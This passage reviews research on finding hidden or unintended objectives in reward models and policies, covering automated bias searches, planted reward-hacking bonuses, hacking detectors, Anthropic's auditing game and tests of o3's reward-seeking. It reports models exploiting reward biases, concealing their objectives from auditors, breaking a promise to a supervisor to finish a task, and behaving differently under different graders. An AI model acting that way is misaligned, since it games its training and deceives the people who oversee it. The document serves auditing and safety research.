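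If the new policy's reward were as misaligned as before, and each run still had a 58.8 per cent chance of showing it, ten clean runs in a row would happen only about once in 7,000 attempts, so the patch evidently made a difference. However, ten clean runs are still compatible with a detection rate of up to 26 per cent, and a rare harmful incentive could easily have a lower rate than that.

The test was also easy because the new policy was trained on a list of named objectives scored by a language model, which is the kind of list Obj-Disco is designed to recover. One of those objectives explicitly discouraged harmful advice. The second round of training did not use the original reward model, which still has whatever flaws it had before. A developer who kept using it would have to add a penalty for the harmful behaviour, and correcting one trait can shift the problem to another, as Lamparth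 and colleagues found with their length penalty.

Using the same method to find the problem and to confirm its removal is also risky. If the policy had moved from describing crimes in detail to something that GPT-4.1 mini doesn't detect, all ten runs would still have shown no problem. A more convincing check would be to give the policies from before and after the patch new harmful requests and count how often each complied. Testing a third policy, trained on the same list with the harmful objective deleted without a replacement, would help show whether the added objective was necessary.

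### How far the lists carry over

The objectives depend on the prompts as well as on the reward model. Chen and colleagues applied Obj-Disco to the DeBERTa reward model with four datasets and obtained a different profile of objectives from each. Anthropic's dialogues produced objectives about factual accuracy and caution on sensitive topics, Reddit summaries produced concise summarising and emotional context, and mathematics and logic prompts produced step-by-step reasoning. The objectives from a Stanford dataset of human preferences included recommendations about flavours and ingredients. The researchers suggest using such profiles to choose training data. The differences also mean that an auditor needs to run a separate search for each kind of prompt the reward model will encounter.

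Another comparison used two reward models on the same dataset. With the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model, the policy learned to refuse harmful requests openly, and with the 1-billion-parameter version it learned to be vague. The objectives named for the smaller model included "Increase cautious ambiguity when addressing controversial topics" (0.37) and more safety disclaimers (0.29). This is a little surprising, since all the Skywork models that Fein and colleagues audited penalised hedging. They audited different models, on questions with correct answers, so the findings may both be true. A quick check would be to add hedges to answers on controversial topics and score them with the smaller model.

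Chen and colleagues also remark that some of the larger Skywork model's weights are much higher than DeBERTa's, with 1.20 for coherence in Skywork compared with 0.66 for factual accuracy in DeBERTa. But reward models use different scales, so a bigger weight may only reflect a wider spread of scores. Dividing each weight by the standard deviation of that reward model's scores would make the weights easier to compare.

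All of these experiments used fairly small models and short training runs of at most 500 steps, with one reward signal at a time, so they don't show how well Obj-Disco would work with the many signals that shape a large commercial model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for interpretability and trend may need careful tuning, and that variation between runs makes exact replication difficult. No independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

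## Searching the reward model directly

Obj-Disco needs saved checkpoints from a trained policy. But a reward model can score any text, so developers can also look for unforeseen objectives before they train a policy. Because they can't score every possible answer, they have to choose which texts to try. In most methods, researchers use a language model to suggest traits that might earn reward, then test each suggestion with counterfactual pairs.

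### Guess, test and mutate

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for traits that a reward model favours but a sensible reader would dislike. In their lay summary for the ICML 2026 conference, they describe the aim as finding such mistakes before they affect the final AI system.

They use two measures for each trait $A$. The first, $R(A)$, is the average reward difference from a fixed-list audit. The second, $J(A)$, is the share of counterfactual pairs in which an LLM judge prefers the answer with the trait, counting ties as half. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stands in for human readers. A trait counts as a bias if

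$$R(A)>0\quad\text{and}\quad J(A)<0.5.$$

The search has six steps:

1. Write a topic, such as requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, and have a language model generate prompts about it. Six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Show a language model several answers to one prompt with their scores, and ask which traits might explain the scores. After merging duplicates, the search starts with about 64 candidates.
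3. Have another language model rewrite answers to add each trait while changing as little else as possible. Then measure $R(A)$ and $J(A)$.
4. Keep the candidates that do best on the two measures together. A trait that adds 0.5 points and wins 10 per cent of the judge's comparisons can survive alongside one that adds 2.0 points and wins 40 per cent, because neither is worse on both measures.
5. Ask a language model for four variations on each survivor and return to step 3. Over five rounds, this tests about 320 candidates per topic.
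6. Test the final candidates on new prompts, using rewriting models from three different companies.

In step 2, the researchers reverse the scores before giving them to the proposer, so it looks for traits of answers that appear to have scored badly but actually scored well. They also don't tell the proposer that they are studying reward models, because it might then repeat biases described in its training data.

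The narrow topics matter because a reward model's preferences can change with the question. For Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model that Wang and colleagues studied, turning text into a list raised the score by 0.02 points on a broad mixture of prompts but by 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides.

### What the search found in Skywork-V2-8B

Skywork-V2-8B ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. The search produced 17 candidate traits in 7 of the 20 topics, after a manual check removed duplicates and traits that people would not mind. Wang and colleagues then tested the candidates on new prompts. They confirmed a trait if the higher reward and the judge's dislike were each statistically significant for at least two of the three rewriting models. Ten traits passed. The table shows five of them and one that failed, with the range of results across the rewriting models.

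| Trait | Topic | Added reward | Judge prefers it | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% | yes |
| Unsourced quotation from an official or agency | Made-up events | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8 to 18% | yes |
| Claim to learn continuously | The model's consciousness | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11 to 12% | yes |
| Suggestion to seek professional help if distressed | Conspiracy theories | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17 to 26% | yes |
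| Encouragement to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | −0.17 to 2.08 | 11 to 55% | yes |
| Ending with "Hope this helps!" | Python errors | 0.88 to 0.96 | 50% | no |

Adding triple spaces is the clearest unforeseen objective. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 1.2-point difference predicts that 77% of people would prefer the version with the extra spaces.

The search found this trait by varying a wrong guess instead of discarding it. One sampled answer contained a typing error, and the proposer suggested that the reward model favoured spelling mistakes. Spelling mistakes lowered the score by 0.40 on average, but the candidate survived, presumably because the judge rated it so poorly. A variation with repeated words lowered the score by 0.76. The next variation, extra spaces, raised it by 0.91 and led to triple spaces.

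Wang and colleagues then measured the effect of triple spaces on all 20 topics. It ranged from +2.37 points for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. The 20 results average 0.07, so an audit with an even mixture of topics would have found almost no effect.

The search found that the reward model favoured invented quotations. In one published pair, the original answer declines to confirm a rumour about a newspaper, and the rewrite adds a denial from an editor who doesn't exist. The researchers suspected that this was a special case of a general preference for invented details, which the search had not identified, so they described the broader trait themselves and tested it. Answers with specific false details about the made-up events scored 2.52 points higher on average, although the judge preferred them in only 15.6 per cent of pairs.

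Two of the ten confirmed traits have weaker support than the others. The first is encouragement to gather evidence. It raised the reward in rewrites by GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but the judge disliked it in those by GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, so it met both parts of the definition only in GPT-5 mini's rewrites. The second is describing the mistakes that lead to getting caught, a trait from requests for help with unethical behaviour. The judge didn't dislike it in Claude Haiku 4.5's rewrites, and it raised the reward by only 0.12 points in Grok 4.1 Fast's, too little to distinguish from zero.

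Length may also explain some of the effects. The instructions tell the rewriting model to keep the length about the same, but several published pairs start from very short refusals. When a user asks about contrails, the original answer is "I can't help with that", and adding the suggestion of professional help more than triples its length. The reward model may be rewarding any added sentence after such a short reply. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length instead would test this.

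### What the search can miss

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the proposer in step 2 can recognise a known preference. They chose three traits that a simple program can detect: opening with a word such as "Sure", using section headings and using lists. For each trait, they made two versions of one reward model, adding a bonus for the trait in one and a penalty in the other. They added random noise to both to imitate the effect of everything else in the answers.

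The proposer could name the opening word even when the bonus was much smaller than the noise. It did best when the trait was neither rare nor nearly universal in the sampled answers. Each result comes from only ten attempts, so a success rate of 80 per cent would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 49 to 94 per cent.

Success with such a weak signal suggests that the proposer relied little on the scores. It may have listed traits that language models often notice, since all three traits in the test are familiar. The test therefore provides little evidence about recall for something as odd as triple spaces. It also covers only the proposals, not the selection and validation that follow.

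Later rounds can make up for some omissions. None of the sampled answers had triple spaces, so the proposer could not have found them by reading the answers. When the researchers compared versions of the search that each tested 320 candidates, five rounds with four variations did better than three rounds with eight, and a single round did worst. However, they ran each version only once. They think the search is unlikely to have missed any obvious and widespread bias, but they don't claim the list is complete.

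### Training a model to explain scores

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of such tests to train a language model to read two answers to a prompt and name traits that might explain why the reward model scored one higher. The trained model can then explain new pairs without a separate search for each.

The explainer first learns to imitate explanations that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs. It then produces several explanations for each of 4,000 further pairs. A rewriting model tests each explanation by adding the trait it names to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise the score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower the score. The researchers then train the explainer with DPO, using explanations that pass both tests as preferred examples and the others as rejected examples.

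One published example shows why the second test is useful. A user asks why waves are always on land, and the proposed trait is an invitation to say which kind of wave the user means. When the rewriting model added this invitation to a poor answer, the score rose from −4.16 to −1.69. But the invitation replaced an irrelevant question about waves on the moon, and removing that question may account for some of the increase. Deleting the invitation from the better answer lowered its score by only 0.31. The explanation passed both tests because any change in the right direction counts, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

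He and colleagues tested the explainer on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. With the best version for each reward model, 41 to 48 per cent of explanations passed both tests, compared with 35 to 38 per cent for GPT-4o and 19 to 23 per cent for a method that chose from a fixed list of attributes. If each edit raised or lowered the score at random, 25 per cent would pass. Training on the reward model's responses helped, but more than half of the explainer's explanations still failed at least one test.

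#### Six ways to look better

To look for undesirable preferences in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers started with 50 pairs of answers. They kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human preference for that pair. GPT-5.5 then combined the remaining explanations into six mechanisms:

- verbosity padding, which repeats the same content at greater length;
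- polished prestige style, which makes ordinary content sound more expert;
- contextual mirroring, which restates details from the user's question;
- scope broadening, which adds related matters that the user didn't ask about;
- assertive decisiveness, which uses firmer wording, such as "should expect" in place of "can expect";
- credibility through quantified uncertainty, which adds precise ranges or levels of confidence.

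The first and fifth resemble the familiar biases towards length and confidence. The last is less obvious and seems to conflict with the fifth, but both could make an answer sound authoritative, the fifth through firm advice and the last through numbers. The evidence for the list is thin, because only pairs that the reward model and people ranked differently could contribute. If they differed on a quarter of the pairs, all six mechanisms would have come from about 12 pairs.

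Human preferences also provided a useful filter. In a separate analysis of 100 pairs, the researchers summarised everything the reward model seemed to favour. Their list of 15 preferences included correcting false premises and answering directly. A search for rewarded traits finds good ones like these as readily as flaws, so somebody still has to decide which are undesirable.

#### Using the explanations to correct the reward

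He and colleagues next tried to remove the undesirable preferences. They took pairs of answers that people had compared, rewrote the rejected answer to add one of the mechanisms, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the answer people had chosen. They mixed these pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones. As a control, they trained another copy of the model on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary.

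| Reward model | Test | Original | Ordinary pairs | Half targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork 1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork 1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

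In the control, ordinary data alone produced 60 to 71 per cent of the improvement on RewardHackBench, a set of tests for exploitable preferences. The targeted pairs made a larger difference on JudgeBiasBench, where they added about 4 to 5 points for the first two reward models. For the Skywork model, they added less than half a point on either test. Accuracy on a general benchmark stayed within about 2 points of the original for all three reward models.

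These tests use fixed answers, so the limit Lamparth and colleagues proved applies here too, and the correction may have moved a preference to another trait instead of removing it.

### Searching judges, single words and preference data

Developers can also search for biases in an LLM judge, which has no numerical score to analyse if it only chooses between answers. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) starts from seven known biases. A larger "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer in each pair so that it shows one of these biases. When the judge chooses the rewritten answer, the researchers ask it to explain its choice in more depth, and the teacher checks the explanation for signs of biases not yet on the list. The researchers keep a new bias if adding it to wrong answers in a second dataset makes the judge err more often.

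The method kept between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven judges. One bias was a preference for new or unusual information, whatever its quality. The judge with 48 biases was also the weakest. Its error rate was 48.6 per cent before any rewriting, and guessing would give 50 per cent. The check has no threshold for statistical significance, so an irrelevant edit could pass because the error rate happened to rise. This is especially likely for a judge that is close to guessing, so some of the weakest judge's 48 biases may be noise.

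Length is another difficulty. In one check, the rewritten answers raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9 to 46.4 per cent, but the rate fell to 27.9 per cent when the researchers cut the answers back to their original length. Lai and colleagues take the remaining 3 points as evidence that length is not the main cause, but most of the effect disappeared. Cutting an answer also removes some of the added bias and may leave the answer unfinished, so the check cannot determine whether length is the main cause.

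#### Every possible one-word answer

All these methods depend on a language model's suggestions. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, avoid this by scoring every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a complete answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This search is exhaustive for one-token answers, so it cannot miss the highest-scoring one.

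They compared ten reward models, some built on Google's Gemma language models and others on Meta's Llama. The Gemma models favoured words about relationships, such as "Love", while the Llama models gave higher ranks to words about individual goals, such as "Freedom". For the Gemma models, the ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five relationship words and no words about individual goals. For the Llama models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3.

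The difference was present before any reward training. To show this, the researchers treated the change from Gemma to Llama as if a reward had caused it and applied the log-ratio formula. Very rare tokens can have huge log ratios, so they weighted each ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

$$\tfrac12(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p).$$

Here $p$ is the probability under Gemma and $q$ is the probability under Llama. A token that rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9 but a weighted score of about 0.000003. A token that rises from 10 to 40 per cent has a log ratio of 1.4 and a weighted score of 0.35. By weighted score, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked next to last, ahead of a formatting mark.

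Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from Gemma and Llama on identical comparisons. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but did not close. Closing it took roughly 100,000 or more in their experiments. Two reward models that other researchers had trained by a different method still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

The method is hard to extend to longer answers, because the two families share about 85,500 tokens, which gives over 7 billion possible two-token answers. Earlier work used optimisation to find high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens and saw similar patterns, but this could not guarantee finding the best one. A one-word answer also cannot show triple spaces, padding or flattery.

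#### Starting from the comparisons

A developer can look even earlier, at the human comparisons that will train the reward model. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to learn interpretable descriptions of these comparisons. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives plain-language principles that explain the annotators' choices, and tests them with AI annotators. Both methods can expose a bias in the data that nobody had listed beforehand.

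This can help a developer correct the source of a preference, but the data don't fully determine what the reward model learns. The Gemma and Llama reward models learned from the same comparisons but ranked words differently, and analysing the comparisons alone could not have revealed that difference.

### Before training or after

Searching a reward model requires only the ability to score text with it, so a developer can do it before any reinforcement learning. The search can also test answers that no existing policy writes. This helps if a later policy might write them, but some of the preferences the search finds will never affect anyone.

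In the exact solution for the ideal policy, the effect of a bonus depends heavily on how often the reference model already shows the trait. Suppose β is 0.5 and the reference model uses triple spaces in one answer in a billion. A bonus of 1.2 points multiplies the odds by $e^{2.4}$, or about 11, which raises the rate to only about 11 in a billion. If the same model invents details in 10 per cent of its answers to questions about made-up events, a bonus of 2.52 points raises that to about 94 per cent. A weaker penalty would favour triple spaces more, but the policy would have to write them before training could reinforce them. At the original rate, the chance of that happening even once in a million answers is about 0.1 per cent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, but they think these are still worth knowing because it is hard to predict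 which will appear.

Other reward-model biases do reach policies. *BiasReducer* (2026) reports GRPO experiments with two small language models, each trained against an original reward model and an edited version. The edits reduced verbosity and sycophancy in the resulting policies while preserving the quality of their answers. Ordinary models already show these well-known biases, so training could easily reinforce them.

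Methods that examine behaviour, such as Obj-Disco, consider only traits that changed during an actual training run, so they waste little effort on preferences the policy cannot reach. But by then the developer has already paid for the run, and in the goblin case users had already met the behaviour. The change may also come from imitation or a side effect, whereas counterfactual pairs test the reward itself. Both approaches depend on the choice of prompts, since Wang and colleagues wrote their 20 topics by hand and Obj-Disco covers only the prompts it samples. The experiments can't show which approach has higher recall, because nobody knows all the objectives in the reward models tested.

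Both approaches depend on which traits a language model identifies and how it judges them. In the search of Skywork-V2-8B, a trait cannot count as a bias if both the reward model and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, favour it. The judge can also reject a trait that some people would welcome. For example, the confirmed biases include suggesting professional help to a distressed user, which a safety team might well want to reward. Obj-Disco can list an objective that its judge doesn't disapprove of, but it still relies on its proposer and judge.

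Adding "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 points with all three rewriting models, but Wang and colleagues did not confirm it as a bias because the judge showed no preference. That is reasonable for a single answer, but a judge that sees only one answer at a time can overlook how tiresome the phrase would become if a policy ended every answer about Python with it, as happened with ChatGPT's goblins. A developer who wants to catch such habits should keep a list of everything the reward model favours, including traits the judge does not penalise. Counting a fixed phrase at each checkpoint takes almost no effort, and if the phrase becomes more common, the developer can change the reward before the run ends.

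## Tests with objectives planted on purpose

Nobody knows the recall of Obj-Disco or of a direct search on a real reward model, because nobody has a complete list of what such a model favours. A search that finds six genuine objectives has a recall of 75 per cent if the reward model has eight objectives and 10 per cent if it has 60. The developer cannot tell these cases apart from the six phrases alone.

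Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and count the marked fish in a second catch. If one search found ten objectives, a second found eight, and four were on both lists, the same method would give an estimate of $10\times8/4=20$ objectives in total. This assumes that the two searches miss different things, but searches that use similar language models will tend to notice the same traits. If seven objectives were on both lists, the estimate would fall to about 11, regardless of how many odd traits neither search could recognise. The estimate also depends on what counts as one objective, since "padding" could be one or several.

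Researchers therefore plant a known objective without telling the auditor, then check whether the auditor finds it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy did this with bonuses for three familiar traits, and Chen and colleagues built some of their test rewards from three known objectives. In more elaborate tests, researchers plant a bias in the reward signal during a full training run, or plant an objective in the policy itself.

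### A bonus hidden in the reward

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used two LLM judges. One scores each answer from 0 to 1 by a written rubric. The other looks for a single planted trait and returns 1 if it finds the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The policy trains on the sum

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b_{\text{target}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

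The planted trait adds a bonus of 0.5 to the rubric score, so an answer that scores 0.6 and has the trait receives a total reward of 1.1, more than a perfect answer without the trait. The researchers record the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they can see when the policy begins to receive the bonus.

They planted four biases, one at a time:

- lexical, which favours particular wording, such as "empower" or a closing "feel free";
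- tone, which favours polite or reassuring closing phrases;
- self-praise, which favours statements that the answer meets the user's needs;
- format, which favours a fixed three-part structure.

Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct (instructions with specific requirements) and HealthBench (medical questions). The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, but not in those with the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench. They suspect that these two behaviours were too rare in the policy's answers for training to reinforce them. A method that examined only changes in behaviour could therefore have found at most six of the eight planted objectives, a recall of 75 per cent. Scoring counterfactual pairs with the reward signal could have exposed the other two.

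The researchers dated the start of the hacking to when the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers that showed the trait had both exceeded their own thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The table also gives an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio below 1 means the trait was less common in answers that did well on the rubric than in answers that did badly.

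| Dataset and bias | Start of hacking (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

Within each dataset, the biases with lower odds ratios took longer to appear. A plausible reason is that a trait common in good answers spreads along with them, while the lower rubric scores of bad answers slow the spread of traits common in them. Wang and colleagues report that the relationship holds for other bonus sizes, but their figures are less clear. With α at 0.3 or 1.0, the format bias had a higher odds ratio than the lexical bias on HealthBench but took two to four times as long to appear. These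 runs used different datasets, so the comparison leaves the explanation uncertain but doesn't refute it.

Once hacking began, it usually spread fast. In the HealthBench lexical run, the share of answers with the planted wording rose from 20 per cent at step 93 to 60 per cent at step 111. The format bias was the exception, taking 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each trait, it produced the required format only 66 per cent of the time, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other three traits. A larger bonus did not make the format spread faster, which suggests that the spread was limited by the model's ability to produce the format.

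Sudden changes are a problem for a method that relies on a few checkpoints. If these runs had ended at step 500 with a checkpoint every 125 steps, as in some of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the self-praise would have appeared only at the last checkpoint, so Obj-Disco could not have learned a weight for it. A jump in the average score from 0 to 1 at that checkpoint would also fail Obj-Disco's trend test, because the average squared error would be 0.25, above the limit of 0.12.

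The planted biases also made the policies worse at their tasks. Training on HealthBench raised the benchmark score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a planted bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus. On VerInstruct, the model with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for the model without a planted bias. But the model with the bonus scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with an LLM judge (10.5 compared with 8.5). Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the hacked models' habits may have raised their scores from that judge as well.

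### Finding the bias in training logs

Wang and colleagues also built a detector, a language model with tools for reading and analysing training logs. It has access to each prompt, answer, rubric and total score, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers and proposes a shortcut that the policy may have learned. It then measures how common the shortcut is at various training steps and narrows down when the shortcut began.

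The better of two versions detected hacking in all six hacked runs. Its dates were on average 20 steps from the reference dates, and four of the six fell within the range given by the different thresholds. Two simpler monitors, which judged a few answers at a time without comparing steps, each missed three of the six runs. Only one of these monitors had access to the total score, so access to the score alone was not enough to detect every hacked run.

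The detector raised an alarm on all six runs in the evaluation, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for recall of 54 to 100 per cent. The evaluation left out the two runs in which the policy had not exploited the bonus. A detector that raised an alarm on every run would have had the same recall, so we don't know how often this one would raise a false alarm.

The detector was better at identifying when behaviour changed than what had changed. In the HealthBench lexical run, it labelled the problem "length inflation", although its evidence mentioned the "feel free" phrase. In the tone run, it reported padding with commentary about the answer. A developer who acted on these labels might penalise long answers and leave the bonus in place. Recall is therefore lower when counting correctly identified objectives instead of alarms, and the exact figure depends on how closely a description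 must match the planted objective.

A label that doesn't match the planted bias could still be partly right, because the researchers know which bias they planted but not everything else the reward favours. The rubric judge is "unbiased" only in the sense that they added no bonus to it, and it may have preferences of its own, perhaps including one for length. In a check of 24 training steps, its scores differed from the researchers' own by 0.095 on average on a 0-to-1 scale. This suggests that it measured quality reasonably well, but doesn't rule out a consistent preference for some trait.

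The detector's tools also included checks for known kinds of reward hacking, and the researchers chose the planted biases from published categories. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the detector can recognise familiar biases than that it can find unfamiliar ones, such as a preference for triple spaces.

Intermediate checkpoints help the detector identify when a behaviour began. During development, a version of the detector that used a different language model concentrated on the first and final steps of the VerInstruct lexical run. It detected the hacking but dated its start to step 631, whereas the reference date was step 116.

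### A model trained to please reward models

The planted biases above were part of the reward signal. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test in which the researchers planted an objective in the policy. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to recipes with chocolate even when the recipe is for an omelette. They then trained the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in three ways:

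1. They trained it on documents written by a language model which described the 52 biases as facts about reward models.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, leaving out the other five.
3. They trained it not to admit why it behaved this way, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

The finished model also exploited biases that the second stage had left out. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models favour them. Anthropic therefore concludes that the model had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believes reward models score highly. "Belief" here means information stored in the model that affects what it does, not necessarily anything like human conviction. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later reproduced the model with the open model Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the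 Auditing Game Model Organism*, and again found that the objective extended beyond the behaviours in training.

Four teams of researchers then investigated the original model without knowing how their colleagues had trained it. After a period of open investigation, each team received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other bad behaviours with the same cause. The trainers knew the answer, so they could grade the reports.

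Three teams attributed the behaviour to reward-model biases and identified the 52 biases. All three had access to the training data and made their breakthrough when they found the small part of it that described the biases. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed. This is consistent with data access being crucial, but if exactly one team was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a 25 per cent chance that it would be this one. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams and notes that real cases may have no small set of documents that explains the whole problem.

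The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and, among the sparse-autoencoder features that became active, found one that responded to the documents about reward-model biases. An ordinary search of the training data for text with a similar meaning found the documents equally well, so the result is weaker evidence than it first seemed that this method can extract knowledge the model was hiding.

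The features were more useful when the auditor started from the behaviour. While the model was writing a chocolate omelette recipe, features connected with reward-model biases were active, and switching them on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. A search for text similar to the recipe would find only more recipes, and comparing answers can't provide evidence about the cause of a behaviour.

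### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Anthropic's model learned its objective from training designed to instil it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a similar tendency in checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted to know whether the model's behaviour depends on what it believes a grader (the automated system that scores its answers) rewards.

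The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained each copy on a different set of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses the two preferences. The documents describe these preferences but don't show a model acting on them, so the copies can't imitate an example. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

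The copies then faced a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. They could complete the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often they did so.

| Checkpoint | Documents describe a grader that rewards completion | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

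The odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high in the first condition as in the second for the late checkpoint, and about twice as high for the early one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at a rate close to 87 per cent before it saw any documents, so most of the difference comes from the fall in that rate when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty. Those documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed, but the model still mostly kept its promise. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

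The documents describe situations quite similar to the test, so this experiment alone might exaggerate the effect. But the researchers found a related trend with harmless features of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the late checkpoint followed the grader's supposed preference more strongly than the early one. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less during training. The evidence about o3 all comes from one training run, and the increase was weaker or uncertain in some of the evaluations.

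Højmark and colleagues also planted known objectives to test the method. They trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. An early version of the method used documents that described only one party's preference at a time, and it couldn't tell the copies apart. For instance, the copy trained to please the leadership inferred that the leadership would agree with whichever party the documents described. The researchers discovered this flaw because they knew each copy's objective, and it led them to give two parties conflicting preferences.

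The revised method identified the right party in most cases, but the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers think they had not trained this copy thoroughly enough, and other checks support this. In any test with a planted objective, a failure to find it may mean either that the method missed it or that the planting didn't work.

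### When behaviour points to the wrong reward

These two experiments undermine a basic assumption of inferring a reward from behaviour. A trait can become more common because the model has learned that graders reward it, even if its training never rewarded that trait. In Anthropic's experiment, an auditor who compared the model before and after training would have found the extra behaviours and might have listed them as objectives of the reward signal.

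Suppose one of the five behaviours left out of the second stage rose from 2 to 30 per cent of answers. Its odds would have increased 21-fold, so with β at 0.1 the log-ratio formula would give it a reward advantage of $0.1\times\log 21\approx0.30$, although the true advantage is zero. This error differs from partial identifiability, where several rewards fit the behaviour equally well, because here the formula gives a definite but wrong answer. Obj-Disco would probably reject such a behaviour when it checked candidates against the actual reward scores, unless the behaviour had spread alongside a rewarded trait.

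A false belief can also hide a real objective. If the reward favours broken promises but the model has learned to believe that graders reward honesty, the model may rarely break a promise. Training then has few chances to reinforce promise-breaking, and an auditor who looks only at the answers could conclude that the reward favours honesty.

An auditor with access to both the reward signal and the model can separate the possible causes with two tests. The first is to use the reward signal to score counterfactual pairs that differ only in the trait. The second is to change the model's beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, and see whether the trait becomes more or less common.

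| Main cause of the change | Trait raises the reward | Trait depends on beliefs about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reinforcement | yes | no |
| Belief about the grader | no | yes |
| Both | yes | yes |
| Imitation or a side effect | no | no |

The results would rarely be this clear-cut. The second test also requires extra training, and a negative result might mean only that the new belief didn't take hold. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably.

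The distinction affects how a developer can correct the behaviour. Removing a bonus from the reward should weaken a behaviour that the bonus reinforced, but it may do little to a behaviour based on what the model has learned elsewhere about graders. Penalising that behaviour could teach the model only that this grader penalises it. The model might then behave well under that grader and differently when it predicts that another will be used.

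### How closely planted objectives resemble natural ones

An auditor's success can depend heavily on how the researchers planted the objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations, and all the models were also trained not to confess. An automated investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

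With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best additional tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of text, raised this to 58.0 per cent. But the tool succeeded in 83 to 87 per cent of attempts on models trained on documents, which implies only about 31 per cent on those trained on conversations. A researcher who tested it only on models trained on documents would have greatly overestimated its recall on the others. Anthropic's model had also learned about its biases from documents, and finding those documents allowed three teams to succeed.

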